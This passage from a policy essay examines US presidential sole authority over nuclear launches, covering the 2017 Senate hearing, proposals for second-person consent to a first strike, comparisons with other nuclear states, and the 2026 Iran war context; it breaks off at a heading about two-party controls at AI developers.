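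Officers' readiness to disobey could also weaken deterrence. A law could require a second person's consent only for first use, but an officer's private doubts about a president would extend to retaliation too, and might lead the officer to hesitate during a real missile attack on the United States.

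## The Senate hearing of November 2017

On November 14, 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a public hearing on the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. It lasted just under two hours. The witnesses were General Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command; Feaver; and Brian McKeon, a lawyer who had been the Pentagon's acting policy chief under President Obama. Senators asked Kehler what would happen if an officer balked at a president's nuclear order.

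### Why the committee met

That August, Trump had warned that further North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". He had also said the United States might have no choice but to "totally destroy" North Korea. His national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, had raised the possibility of a preventive war, an attack on a country that is not about to strike. Benjamin Cardin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, said voters at his town hall meetings usually asked about local matters, but more and more were now asking whether a president could really order a nuclear attack without any controls.

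Bob Corker, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the committee, had publicly worried about Trump's fitness for office, as Bell (2017) recounts in *A Nuclear Reckoning*. He had also announced his retirement, which probably made it easier to hold the hearing. He did not repeat his doubts that day, and he said at the start that he would oppose any change that weakened deterrence or allies' confidence.

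No foreign affairs committee of either chamber had examined the subject since 1976, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker Statement at Hearing on Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. A subcommittee led by Representative Clement Zablocki held the earlier hearings, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *First use of nuclear weapons* (1976). Nixon's presidency had raised doubts about leaving the decision to one person, and several bills on first use were pending. The Congressional Research Service had written a study to prepare the members, covering who could order nuclear use in the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China. It also covered predelegation and the safety of the weapons.

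The law did not change afterward. Nearly ten years later, campaigners were still seeking a statute that would bar a president from being the first to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) records a conference on whether the Constitution would allow such a statute.

### The hearing two weeks earlier

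On October 30, 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had questioned Defense Secretary James Mattis and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson. The transcript, published in 2019 as *The Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, deals mostly with two laws, passed in 2001 and 2002, that presidents were still using to justify attacks on terrorist groups. But North Korea came up repeatedly, and both secretaries accepted that Congress had not authorized force against it, so an attack would have to rest on the president's own constitutional powers.

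Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Mattis whether the president could launch a nuclear first strike without the approval of Congress. Mattis said he preferred not to discuss a hypothetical. When Markey persisted, Mattis said he could imagine first use if an enemy was about to launch and there was no other way to stop it. Tillerson later added that no president had ever given up the option of striking first, and that giving it up would materially weaken deterrence. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, distinguished that option from the certainty of retaliation, which he said had kept the peace.

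Markey then asked Mattis to go through the steps a president would have to take, including any consultation. Corker cut in before Mattis could answer. He said the subject deserved more than a one-minute response and promised a full hearing. He held it in November, but neither secretary appeared, so Mattis did not answer Markey's question at either hearing.

### What the witnesses said the system requires

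All three witnesses in November agreed that only the president can order nuclear use. They gave different accounts of what else has to happen.

Kehler's main requirement was that the order be legal. He said that as head of Strategic Command he had to give military advice, raise any concerns, and follow a legal order or refuse an illegal one. Cardin asked whether he would disobey an order for a nuclear first strike that he judged disproportionate, and Kehler said yes. He also agreed that he would have to decide for himself even if the White House told him the strike was legal.

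Corker asked Kehler about an order that came "out of the blue", without any discussion in the National Security Council. Kehler replied that he had never felt he had to vet orders through the council. He would have consulted the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and their lawyers, but that was his own practice as commander, and he did not claim that the president had to follow any particular procedure.

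McKeon put more weight on consultation. He told the committee that the president "would not make this decision by himself", because the system brings in the National Security Council and senior advisers. This was a prediction, and McKeon cited no rule that would make an order invalid if the president skipped consultation. When Markey asked whether the law required the president to consult anyone or get anyone's approval, McKeon replied that under the Constitution the president would have to go to Congress first, unless the country was under attack or about to be.

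McKeon reasoned that a war with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would be so large that only Congress could authorize starting it. He cited a 2011 Justice Department opinion on Libya, under which a president needs congressional approval for prolonged and substantial engagements that put American personnel at significant risk. A senior officer on the Joint Staff had recently written to members of the House that finding and destroying all of North Korea's nuclear program would take a ground invasion. An invasion would clearly meet that test. A single missile strike fits it less well, since a president could claim it would be over in an hour and expose few American troops, though McKeon would presumably answer that North Korea would retaliate.

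Feaver repeated that a president needs many other people to carry out a strike. If no attack were under way, he said, many officers and lawyers would weigh in, so the president would have to do more than persuade one officer by telephone. If the country were under attack, he thought the system would carry out the president's order.

Feaver also complicated McKeon's argument about Congress. The Korean War of 1950–53 ended in an armistice, not a peace treaty, and the UN Security Council had passed resolutions on North Korea during the war and since. A president might claim that these already gave a legal basis for an attack. Feaver stressed that he was not a lawyer and suggested that Corker call some lawyers.

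### "And then what happens?"

Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Kehler whether the lack of proper vetting would make an order illegal if there was time to deliberate. Kehler said no, but the commander would have to determine whether the order was legal. In that position, he would have said, "I have a question about this," and then, "I am not ready to proceed."

"And then what happens?" Johnson asked.

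Kehler began with "Well", and the room laughed. He then said, "As I say, I do not know exactly," and called the scenarios hypothetical. Johnson pointed out that the committee was holding a hearing on them. Kehler said, "This is the human factor in our system. The human factor then kicks in."

Johnson took some comfort from this. He suggested that the president's authority had limits because people would ask questions when there was time. Kehler agreed, and said that in some circumstances he would have called a halt even under time pressure. But he ended by reminding Johnson that the president had the authority to decide.

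Kehler was confident about pausing but could not say how the pause would end. His answer was candid, because the system has no procedure for settling such a disagreement. He also described delaying an order, which senators tended to confuse with refusing it. An officer who says he is not ready to proceed is asking for more time and may still carry out the order once he has his answer.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, then asked what a president could do about an officer who refused outright. McKeon's answer was more definite than Kehler's and considerably less reassuring. He said the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to act. If the commander still resisted, he said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander". He added that the country would then have a real constitutional crisis.

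Feaver did not say what would follow a refusal. In his written statement, he listed how people at each level would behave as an open question, including whether they would recognize a properly authenticated order as legal. He claimed only that their questions would slow an order.

After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler in writing for cases from the past 50 years in which American officers had refused an order they considered unlawful. Kehler named none, replying that he knew of no instance in which anyone had intentionally given American officers an unlawful order, and of many in which lawyers had raised and resolved problems before an order went out. His reply supports his view that legal review catches most problems early, but it gives no evidence about what officers do when the review fails or a president ignores it.

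### What they advised Congress to do

Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, made the most direct proposal of the day when he cited the two-person rule and asked whether at least one other person, such as the vice president, should have to approve a first strike.

McKeon answered with the legal saying that hard cases make bad law. He doubted that it was wise to dilute the president's authority by requiring another official's agreement. Later he told Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, that changing the process out of distrust for one president would set an unfortunate precedent for future ones. Before the hearing, he had tried to think of a principled way to limit the commander in chief within the executive branch and found it hard.

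His caution about precedent is sensible if the remedy is aimed at one person, but a rule could bind every president equally. Markey had pointed out on October 30 that he first introduced his bill on first use in September 2016, when he expected Hillary Clinton to win. If Congress should not act while it distrusts a president, it may never act. The foreign affairs committees took up the subject after Nixon, then not again for 41 years, when Trump was president. McKeon's difficulty in finding a principled limit is the stronger objection.

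But he urged Congress to assert its power over the decision to go to war, because the executive branch would always be inclined to say that it could act alone. He quoted the law professor Harold Koh, who had told senators before the 1991 Gulf War that "silence has a sound". On this view, Congress's silence does not give a president permission.

Kehler opposed any legislation for the time being. He argued that nobody could foresee every scenario, so limits written for some might weaken deterrence in others. He also warned that conflicting signals could confuse or even paralyze the forces at a critical moment. He wanted better training in the existing safeguards and more money for the communications system.

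Scenarios in which an attack may be imminent are hard to foresee. McKeon thought that missiles on launch pads, together with good intelligence that North Korea meant to fire them at the United States, would clearly count as imminent, and that merely possessing such missiles would not. Many cases lie between those two. If a rule exempted responses to an imminent attack, someone, probably the president, would have to judge these cases. But Congress might still be able to write a workable rule for a plainly unprovoked strike.

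Feaver was the most open to change. He divided the command system into hardware (equipment), software (rules) and "wetware" (people), and thought the people mattered most. Tight controls from above can lead subordinates to invent workarounds that their superiors don't know about or fully understand. A new device or rule might therefore fail for reasons that its designers in Washington could not see.

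He preferred reforms that would give the president and his advisers more time, such as better missile defenses and communications that would let more advisers join the call. Merkley pointed out that submarines and bombers already reduce the need to hurry, and Feaver agreed. Feaver also mentioned proposals that would require cabinet officials to certify an order in some circumstances, or require the president to consult Congress first. He considered them worth studying, though all raised constitutional questions.

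The Arms Control Association reported that all three witnesses opposed Udall's idea of a second sign-off. This is accurate for Kehler and McKeon but slightly overstates Feaver's opposition. Feaver told Udall that he did not disagree with McKeon and that such a law would be hard to pass and implement. But he later told Shaheen that he and other academics had been discussing proposals that would leave retaliation alone and add checks only where there was plenty of time. At the end he said he was "very wary" of legislation but would still review the options. He thought even a review that changed nothing would help reassure the public.

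### Distrust of the president and fear of the signal

Most of the others had approached the concern indirectly, but Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said openly that he and his colleagues were worried Trump was "so unstable" and "so volatile" that he might order a nuclear strike wildly out of step with American interests. The witnesses did not address this. Bell, who worked at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought they had carefully avoided the obvious issue.

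Cardin was more concerned with first use than with Trump's temperament. He accepted that a president must be able to answer a Russian attack within minutes. But he thought a nuclear war was more likely to grow out of a conflict with a smaller power such as North Korea, when a president would have time to consult Congress. In his scenario, advisers might warn that a conventional attack on North Korea would cost huge numbers of lives in South Korea and Japan, and someone might then suggest a nuclear first strike to prevent those losses. Cardin said he would like to assure the public that the system would stop an impulsive and irrational decision, but he could not.

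Markey objected to "trusting the generals to be a check on the President". He said the president had hired nearly all of the people who were supposed to resist him, so they would tend to think alike and would give way if he insisted. Kehler had already testified that the secretary of defense interviewed several candidates for his post before recommending him to the president, and McKeon that Obama personally interviewed most candidates for the top commands. The Senate must also confirm the nominees, and both men described the selection as professional, not political. Markey's point still holds in a weaker form, because a president who wanted a compliant commander would have an early say in choosing one.

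Marco Rubio of Florida and James Risch of Idaho, both Republicans, worried more about how other countries would interpret the hearing. Rubio asked his colleagues to "tread lightly". He warned that allies might build nuclear weapons if they came to doubt that the United States would defend them, and that an isolated leader like Kim Jong Un might think American politics would stop a president from acting. He defended "calculated ambiguity", the practice of leaving enemies unsure when the United States would use nuclear weapons, and thought it might have discouraged Saddam Hussein from using chemical or biological weapons in 1991. All three witnesses agreed that ambiguity was still useful.

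Rubio also warned against relying on refusal. He did not want "bunker lawyers" throughout the chain of command disobeying any order they disliked. He said voters know they are giving a president this power when they elect one. This is a serious argument about legitimacy, but voters can't judge years in advance whether a particular strike would be wise.

Risch said North Korea's government would analyze every word of the hearing, and he addressed its leaders directly. He wanted them to understand that the president would decide, quickly if necessary, and that lawyers would not be arguing about proportionality in the heat of battle. Bell noticed that this contradicted the witnesses, who had just offered legal review as the main reassurance. Risch may have been thinking of a missile attack, since he spoke of decisions made in moments, but he did not limit his remarks to that case. Corker replied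 that this was the reason for the hearing.

It is hard to reassure Americans that officers would stop to question an order while also convincing North Korea that nothing would delay one. Limiting the questions to first use would remove much of the conflict, and Rubio himself said that nobody disputed the president's need to respond quickly to an attack. McKeon was more worried about Trump's Twitter account alarming Pyongyang than about anything senators might say. He thought Kim would not understand a claim that the president's own statements didn't matter.

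### Where the hearing left matters

Nobody at the hearing disputed that the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, or that officers must refuse an unlawful order. But these principles conflict when the president insists an order is lawful and the commander believes it is not, and no witness could name a person or body with the authority to settle the disagreement.

The witnesses also could not state the exact test for lawfulness. Young asked whether an order became illegal only if no reasonable person could find it necessary or proportionate, or whether another standard applied. Kehler could not say offhand. McKeon knew of no strict standard and said that courts seldom consider such cases, so senior officers and their lawyers would have to rely on experience.

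The hearing also left unclear whether officers should refuse a first strike because Congress had not authorized it. McKeon's reading of the Constitution seems to imply that they should. When Murphy asked, Kehler agreed that officers would consider legal authority, among other things, but Feaver said they might conclude that the president's powers as commander in chief were enough. Kehler later told Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, that the extent of presidential authority was for Congress to "hammer out" and then pass on to the military. That is hard to reconcile with his advice not to legislate, since without a clear rule from Congress an officer would have to settle the constitutional question during a crisis.

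In written questions, Booker asked whether lawyers would review an order again if the president picked a prepared option. Kehler wrote that, in his view, more legal discussion would be appropriate if the actual situation was completely different from those the planners had considered, but he did not say that any rule required it.

The choice of witnesses partly explains why the hearing left so many questions unresolved. Kehler had retired four years earlier. McKeon no longer had a security clearance, and when Booker asked which documents set out the launch process, McKeon referred him to the Defense Department. The committee called no serving officers, no staff from the Pentagon war room, and none of the military lawyers whose advice Kehler relied on. It also heard no committed advocate of a second consent, such as Blair, and no panel of constitutional scholars who could have tested McKeon's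 argument about war powers against Feaver's doubts.

General Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, answered the same question four days later at a security forum in Canada. In his account, officers who received an unlawful order would offer the president lawful options instead. Hyten was more specific than Kehler about the next step, but he assumed the president would accept an alternative.

Corker had described the session as one of a series on the powers of the executive, and Bell hoped it would begin a much longer review of nuclear policy. The committee collected written questions until the end of that week and published the answers with the transcript in 2019. As in 1976, no change in the law followed, and the president's authority is the same today.

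## Proposals for a second consent at the top

At the 2017 hearing, Senator Udall asked whether someone else, such as the vice president, should have to approve a first strike. Others have made more detailed proposals. Senator Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require an act of Congress. Betts and Waxman would require two cabinet officers to certify an order, and Representative Scott Peters, another California Democrat, would require one. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, want the president to consult more people. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, an arms control analyst, want to give the president more time.

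| Proposal | Who must agree | When it applies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu | Congress, by declaring war and expressly authorizing the strike | Before first use | Bills in both chambers, not law |
| Betts and Waxman | The defense secretary and the attorney general, or people they designate | Except under enemy attack | Scholars' proposal |
| Peters | The defense secretary | Before first use | House bill, not law |
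| Moniz and Nunn | No one | Before and during a crisis | Recommendations |
| Perry and Collina | No one | Mainly when a warning of attack arrives | Recommendations |

### An act of Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), which Markey introduced with six colleagues, would prohibit spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Lieu introduced a companion bill the next day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025).

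The bill's sponsors argue that a nuclear first strike would be a major act of war, and that under the Constitution only Congress can declare war. The bill would also make it easier for officers to recognize an unlawful order, which may matter more. The witnesses in 2017 could not state the exact test for a lawful order, and a general in the Pentagon war room can't settle questions of proportionality in a few minutes. But the general would know whether Congress had declared war. Congress last did so in June 1942, so under this bill an order for a first strike today would be plainly unlawful, and an officer who refused it could defend that decision much more easily.

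Under the bill, the war room would still hold the unlocking codes and could still send the message, so the restriction would depend on officers knowing and following the law.

Markey's bill draws a fairly sharp line between first use and a response, although critics often object that nobody can draw a clear one. Under the bill, a strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or certain allies. This test relies on a nuclear explosion, which is much harder to dispute than an "imminent" attack.

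That definition has drawbacks, however. On its most natural reading, the president could not launch on warning of an attack, because missiles in flight have not yet struck anything. The president also could not hit a North Korean missile as its crew prepared to fire it, the kind of case Mattis had in mind when he defended first use.

A less obvious problem is that the bill makes retaliation depend on two particular officials confirming the attack. If the attack killed the defense secretary, or the emergency call failed to reach the chairman, the president's response would legally be a first use, even if American cities had already been destroyed. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and they could fix it with a k-of-n rule that let any two of, say, six designated officials confirm the attack.

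The bill also does not require a response to be aimed at the attacker. If the two officials confirmed a Russian strike on an ally, nothing in the bill would stop the president from attacking China as well.

The bill would bar a first strike even in a declared war unless Congress had expressly authorized the strike, so Knight-Boyle is wrong to object that it does not account for a president who wants to use nuclear weapons in a war that has already begun. But she is right that the constitutional question is hardest in that case. Congress's claim is strongest when a nuclear strike would start a war, and weaker when Congress has already authorized the war and the president, as commander in chief, is choosing how to fight it. Still, Congress can make rules for the armed forces and could refuse to buy nuclear weapons at all. No court has decided whether it can buy them and then restrict when the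 president may fire them.

The deterrence objection is mainly about allies. The United States promises to defend NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, restated this promise in the U.S. Senate's *Reaffirming Extended Nuclear Deterrence Act of 2026* (2026). Their nonbinding bill ties the promise's credibility to American "capability and resolve". It adds that the promise has made allies less inclined to build their own nuclear weapons.

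Markey's bill would leave the president free to answer a nuclear attack on these allies. But it would weaken the threat to use nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion or a biological attack, because an enemy might bet that Congress would refuse or take too long. Dumbacher describes a similar worry about proposals to declare that American nuclear weapons serve only to deter strategic attack, because allies want the United States to remain willing to use them against any adversary that inflicts extreme damage. It is hard to judge how much Markey's bill would weaken deterrence, since American conventional forces also deter an invasion, and an enemy couldn't be sure how Congress would vote once American troops were dying.

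### Certificates from cabinet officers

Unlike a vote of Congress, which is slow and public, the check Betts and Waxman propose would take perhaps two telephone calls. As Knight-Boyle describes it, the defense secretary would certify that a launch order was valid, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could designate someone else to do this, and neither certification would be necessary "under conditions of enemy attack".

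The best argument for this proposal is that a general or admiral already has to judge whether an order is legal, and may have to defy the president to act on that judgment. Requiring the certificates would give the job to civilians who knew in advance that it was theirs. Officers further down the chain of command would also have a simple test, since an order for first use without both certificates would be incomplete.

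Under Rep. Scott Peters's bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the defense secretary alone would have to certify to the leaders of Congress that a first strike was valid and legal, according to a summary from Peters's office. The leaders would not vote on the strike, but they would learn of it beforehand and could try to talk the president out of it. The bill makes exceptions so that it would not interfere with defending the country or its allies against nuclear attack.

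Neither version requires anyone to judge whether the strike is wise. "Valid" presumably means that the order is genuine and properly given, which overlaps with the authentication the war room already does. An honest attorney general would have to certify a strike that was lawful but disastrous. The certificates are a narrower check than the second consent Udall had in mind, though an official horrified by an order might well find a legal reason to withhold a certificate.

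A certificate could even make a reckless order easier to carry out. Goldsmith pointed out that government lawyers accepted Trump's claim of an armed conflict with drug cartels without questioning it. If an attorney general did the same with a nuclear strike, the order would reach the officer in the war room with the government's highest legal approval, which would make it harder to refuse.

The exception for enemy attack also needs tighter wording. During a conventional war, the enemy may attack American forces every day. If that counted as "conditions of enemy attack", the requirement would lapse in the situation where Kehler thinks first use is most likely. Peters's summary limits its exceptions to nuclear attack, which is safer. Knight-Boyle warns that officials might still argue over whether an exception applied, which could delay a response or confuse the chain of command. That risk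 is real when a warning is ambiguous, but small when the president has called the war room with no attack under way.

She also objects that the certificates would effectively let unelected officials veto an elected president's decision. This is a fair point about democracy, but the current system relies on unelected people too. If the president gives a terrible order today, only military officers can stop it. A defense secretary is at least a civilian confirmed by the Senate, and would be able to block a strike but not order one.

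### Asking until someone agrees

The more serious weakness of a cabinet officer's veto is that the president can dismiss the officer. McKeon told the senators that a president whose commander refused would get a new commander or a new defense secretary. A deputy would normally take over the secretary's duties at once, and the president could then ask the deputy for consent.

The arithmetic is the same as for a president who replaces officers until one obeys. If up to m officials could give the required consent, and each refuses with probability v independently of the others, the president fails only if all m refuse. The probability of that is

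vᵐ

With v = 0.9 and m = 4, the probability that all four officials refuse is 0.66, so the president gets the order through about one time in three even though each official is very likely to refuse. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real value of v for any official.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, as it was for the launch crews. If all four officials would make the same decision for the same reasons, the chance of blocking the order stays at 0.9 however many the president asks. But a president looking for consent will choose replacements who are more likely to give it. If the successive officials would independently refuse with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the chance that all four refuse is about 0.09.

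Requiring certificates from two departments makes an order easier to block, because the president has to find a willing person in both. If the president could ask four people in each department, and each would refuse with probability 0.9, the chance of blocking the order would be 0.66 with one department and 0.88 with two. This is a point in favor of Betts and Waxman's version over Peters's, provided that the certifiers treat their task as a real decision.

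Designating several alternates makes it more likely that the president can reach an approver during an attack, but it also gives the president more chances to find someone who will approve a bad order when there is no attack. In the table below, each alternate is reachable in time with probability 0.7 and refuses a bad order with probability 0.9.

| Officials who may consent | Chance of reaching at least one during an attack | Chance that all refuse a bad order |
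|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 8 | more than 0.999 | 0.43 |

This is the always/never dilemma again, but a law could avoid much of it by treating absence and refusal differently. An alternate could act if the first official was dead or out of contact, but not if that official had refused. The law would also have to stop the president from creating an absence by firing someone. It might, for example, bar anyone who took the post within the past 30 days from consenting to a first strike. A president facing a slow crisis could still replace the secretary a month ahead, but Congress and the public would have time to ask why.

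Even that rule would not help if the president had picked a compliant secretary. Knight-Boyle thinks an official the president appointed is unlikely to be much of a check, and Markey made a similar point about generals. The surest solution is to choose a second person the president can't dismiss.

### Does every two-person proposal fail?

Knight-Boyle's report, which the Federation of American Scientists published in 2025 but whose views are her own, concludes that generic proposals for two-person control "don't hold up under scrutiny". By generic she means proposals that would simply require a second senior official to approve any launch. She gives several reasons:

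- A veto over the president's use of the armed forces would probably be unconstitutional.
- The proposals do not name a suitable second person, and the usual candidate, the defense secretary, is an unelected appointee.
- If the second person were dead or unreachable, or simply disagreed with the president, the United States might be unable to respond to an attack.

The last reason is enough to reject a rule that covers retaliation, because advisers have often missed emergency conferences. For 30 years of the Cold War, the military kept command posts in the air around the clock, with a general aboard who could take over launch orders if an attack destroyed Washington, according to Fortune (2026). It could presumably keep standby approvers just as ready, but this would be expensive, and disagreement would still be possible.

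The same reason is weak for first use, because there is usually time to wait. If consent is refused, the United States still has its conventional forces, and the president can ask again the next day. Delay may be disastrous in rare cases, such as when an enemy is about to launch, but even then the rule would leave the country able to retaliate.

The objection about candidates is weaker than it looks, because Udall had already named one, the vice president. Voters elect the vice president, whom the president can't fire. A military aide with a briefcase for nuclear orders already accompanies the vice president, who would therefore be easier to reach and authenticate. The Twenty-fifth Amendment also gives the vice president a part in deciding whether a president is unable to serve, so a vice president may already have to judge a president.

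Vice presidents are not independent of presidents, who choose them as running mates and can drop them from the next ticket. A vice president might refuse a bad order only 70 percent of the time. But the president could not move on to someone else, so m would be 1 and the chance of blocking the order would be 0.7. That is slightly better than the chance with a line of four cabinet officers who would each refuse 90 percent of the time, because the president could go on to the next officer after each refusal.

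Garrett Graff, a journalist who has written about plans for surviving a nuclear war, told Fortune that if the president died, launch authority would pass at once to the vice president or another designated successor. If the vice president took over, a two-person rule would require someone else to give the second consent.

The constitutional objection remains, and choosing the vice president probably makes it worse, because the president can't dismiss the vice president. If the second person can be dismissed, the president keeps ultimate control of the armed forces, which makes the rule easier to defend in court but also easier to get around. Requiring consent from someone he can't dismiss creates a real check, but it also gives force to the argument that Congress has divided a command the Constitution gives to one person. Giving the veto to the speaker of the House instead would raise a separate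 problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't keep a veto over executive decisions for one of its chambers. A veto for one of its members looks even more doubtful.

Knight-Boyle ends by suggesting that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating the weapons would remove its risks. Her survey shows convincingly that every alternative has drawbacks, but not that all of them are worse than letting one person start a nuclear war. A rule limited to first use would also avoid her strongest practical objection. Her political argument is stronger. She doubts that both chambers of Congress would pass such a law even in favorable conditions, and she expects that no president would accept new limits voluntarily. Even if one did, the next president could abolish them.

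### More consultation and more time

The proposals by Moniz and Nunn, then co-chairs of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, avoid the constitutional argument by leaving the decision with the president. They want better procedures within the executive branch for planning nuclear use, and regular ways of consulting and briefing Congress, according to the organization's *NTI Releases New Legal Analysis*. They argue that the present procedures favor "speed over consultation and deliberation" and date from a different era.

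Their strongest point is that a president who has discussed hard cases beforehand is less likely to make a bad decision in a hurry. Advisers can also change a president's mind even if they cannot stop him. But consultation helps least in the case that worried the senators in 2017, a president who does not want advice, because he could skip the meeting or ignore everyone in it. Congress could make consultation a legal duty. An officer might then treat an order given without it as defective, which would bring the proposal closer to a consent requirement.

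Moniz and Nunn would also change nuclear forces to give leaders longer to decide. This is Perry and Collina's main aim, and they would pursue it by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option of launching them on warning. If the missiles could not be launched within minutes, a president could not fire them in response to a false alarm that experts might correct a quarter of an hour later. In a passage Knight-Boyle quotes, they argue that deterrence does not depend on answering a nuclear attack at once.

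This protects well against false alarms but poorly against a rash first strike, because submarines at sea could still fire about 15 minutes after an order. To slow down a determined president, the Navy would have to take its missiles off alert too, but those are the weapons that make it safe to wait.

Weaver, the former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking missiles off alert. The Minuteman's guidance system runs continuously, and when crews switch it off for maintenance it often fails to restart properly, so nobody could be sure how many missiles would return to service or how long it would take. He also fears that if the United States and Russia both took missiles off alert, they would race to restore them in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike.

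The first objection concerns an old missile, and engineers could design a replacement that tolerates being switched off. The second is harder to dismiss. Still, Russia would gain less from striking the silos first because American submarines mean that such an attack would not disarm the United States. Weaver himself thinks that launching on warning matters much less once the military has put bombers on alert and sent more submarines to sea. Knight-Boyle replies that an adversary might see those steps as preparation for an attack.

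Feaver's preferred way to gain time, better missile defense, has a similar drawback. A defense that could stop a large attack would let the president wait, but Russia and China have cited American defenses as a reason for developing new nuclear weapons, and they could also build more missiles to overwhelm it.

Another proposal, which Dumbacher calls "decide under attack", would have the president choose to retaliate when a warning arrives but order the military to wait until a set hour before launching. This would preserve the president's decision even if the attack killed him, and it would leave time to discover a false alarm. She doubts the military would adopt it, because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence. The proposal also would not restrain a first strike.

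### What other nuclear states do

The United States is not unusual in giving the launch decision to one leader, at least on paper. Practice can differ from the formal rules, and outsiders know much less about it.

| State | Formal rule | What outsiders know or believe about practice |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Published doctrine gives the decision to the president | At least two of three senior officials reportedly must authorize a strike |
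| Britain | Only the prime minister can authorize nuclear use | Each missile submarine carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government |
| France | The president gives the order | No requirement for a second consent is publicly known |
| China | The Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces | It is unclear whether its chairman, Xi Jinping, could order a strike alone |
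| India | A political council that the prime minister chairs authorizes use | It is unclear whether other members could block the prime minister |
| Pakistan | A National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister | Outsiders generally believe that the army has the most influence |
| North Korea | A 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system | Nobody outside knows how the automatic strike would work |

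Russia is the most relevant comparison because its leaders would also have only minutes to respond to an American attack. If two of the three satchel holders must agree to a launch, then a country with a huge arsenal and the same time pressure has accepted a second consent, which would weaken the claim that such a rule is incompatible with deterrence. But the evidence for this requirement is a belief that Wellerstein reports is common among outsiders, and the published doctrine mentions only the president.

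The reported Russian rule might also restrain the president very little. He would need only the defense minister or the chief of the general staff to agree, and he appoints both, so he could replace one who refused. The same doubt applies to the committees in China, India and Pakistan, because a council's legal description is not enough to tell whether it can check its chairman or only gives him a place to announce his decision.

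### The Iran war and the bills in Congress

The war with Iran made first use a practical question. On April 7, 2026, Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make a deal and open the Strait of Hormuz, then announced a cease-fire later that day. On April 23 he said he would not use a nuclear weapon against Iran, and that nobody should ever be allowed to use one (Davenport, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*, 2026). He asked, "Why do I need it?" (Landers and Finnegan, *Trump says he won't use nuclear weapons in Iran*, 2026), but he was describing his intentions, which he could change.

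The worry returned in the autumn. In late October, the disarmament campaign Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump’s threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) alleged that Trump had threatened several times to use nuclear weapons once the November midterm elections were over. Two days later, more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). The conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson also warned that Trump might consider one, which led people across the political spectrum to call on Trump to rule it out, according to Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026).

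The bills have not advanced despite this pressure. PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview* lists Lieu's bill as still in committee. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. Senate, 2025), but it has not become law. Dumbacher noted that few members had signed on to such bills and thought the bills were unlikely to advance, although she considered limits on a first strike more achievable than limits on retaliation. Early in the war, Goldsmith wrote in Executive Functions that statutory reform was "not on the table". He wanted Congress instead to press the White House about its war aims, including the most extreme scenarios.

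Public opinion is probably not the main obstacle. In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear launches. But people who are uncomfortable with the present rule may not favor a particular replacement, and the survey predates the war.

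Congress's votes on the conventional war with Iran suggest how difficult it would be to restrict the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Senate backed legislation directing Trump to halt military action against Iran. Trump called the measure "meaningless" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump criticizes Senate after bipartisan vote to limit US action*). In July, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) argued that he had defied Congress and disregarded constitutional limits on war. In November the Senate rejected another attempt to restrict the strikes, with three Republicans joining the Democrats (Israel National News, *Senate rejects bid to restrict Trump's Iran strikes*, 2026).

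A president who ignores Congress about a conventional war might also ignore a law on first use. But the nuclear law is more urgent, because Congress can keep trying to end a long war but would have no second chance after a nuclear strike. It might also be more effective, because a first strike depends on a few officers obeying one order at one moment, and a clear statute might influence them even if the president had ignored it.

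The Democrats' victory in the midterms may improve a bill's prospects, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, concluded that the victory did not create a straightforward way to end even the conventional war. Any of these bills that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

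## Two-party controls at AI developers and whom they bind

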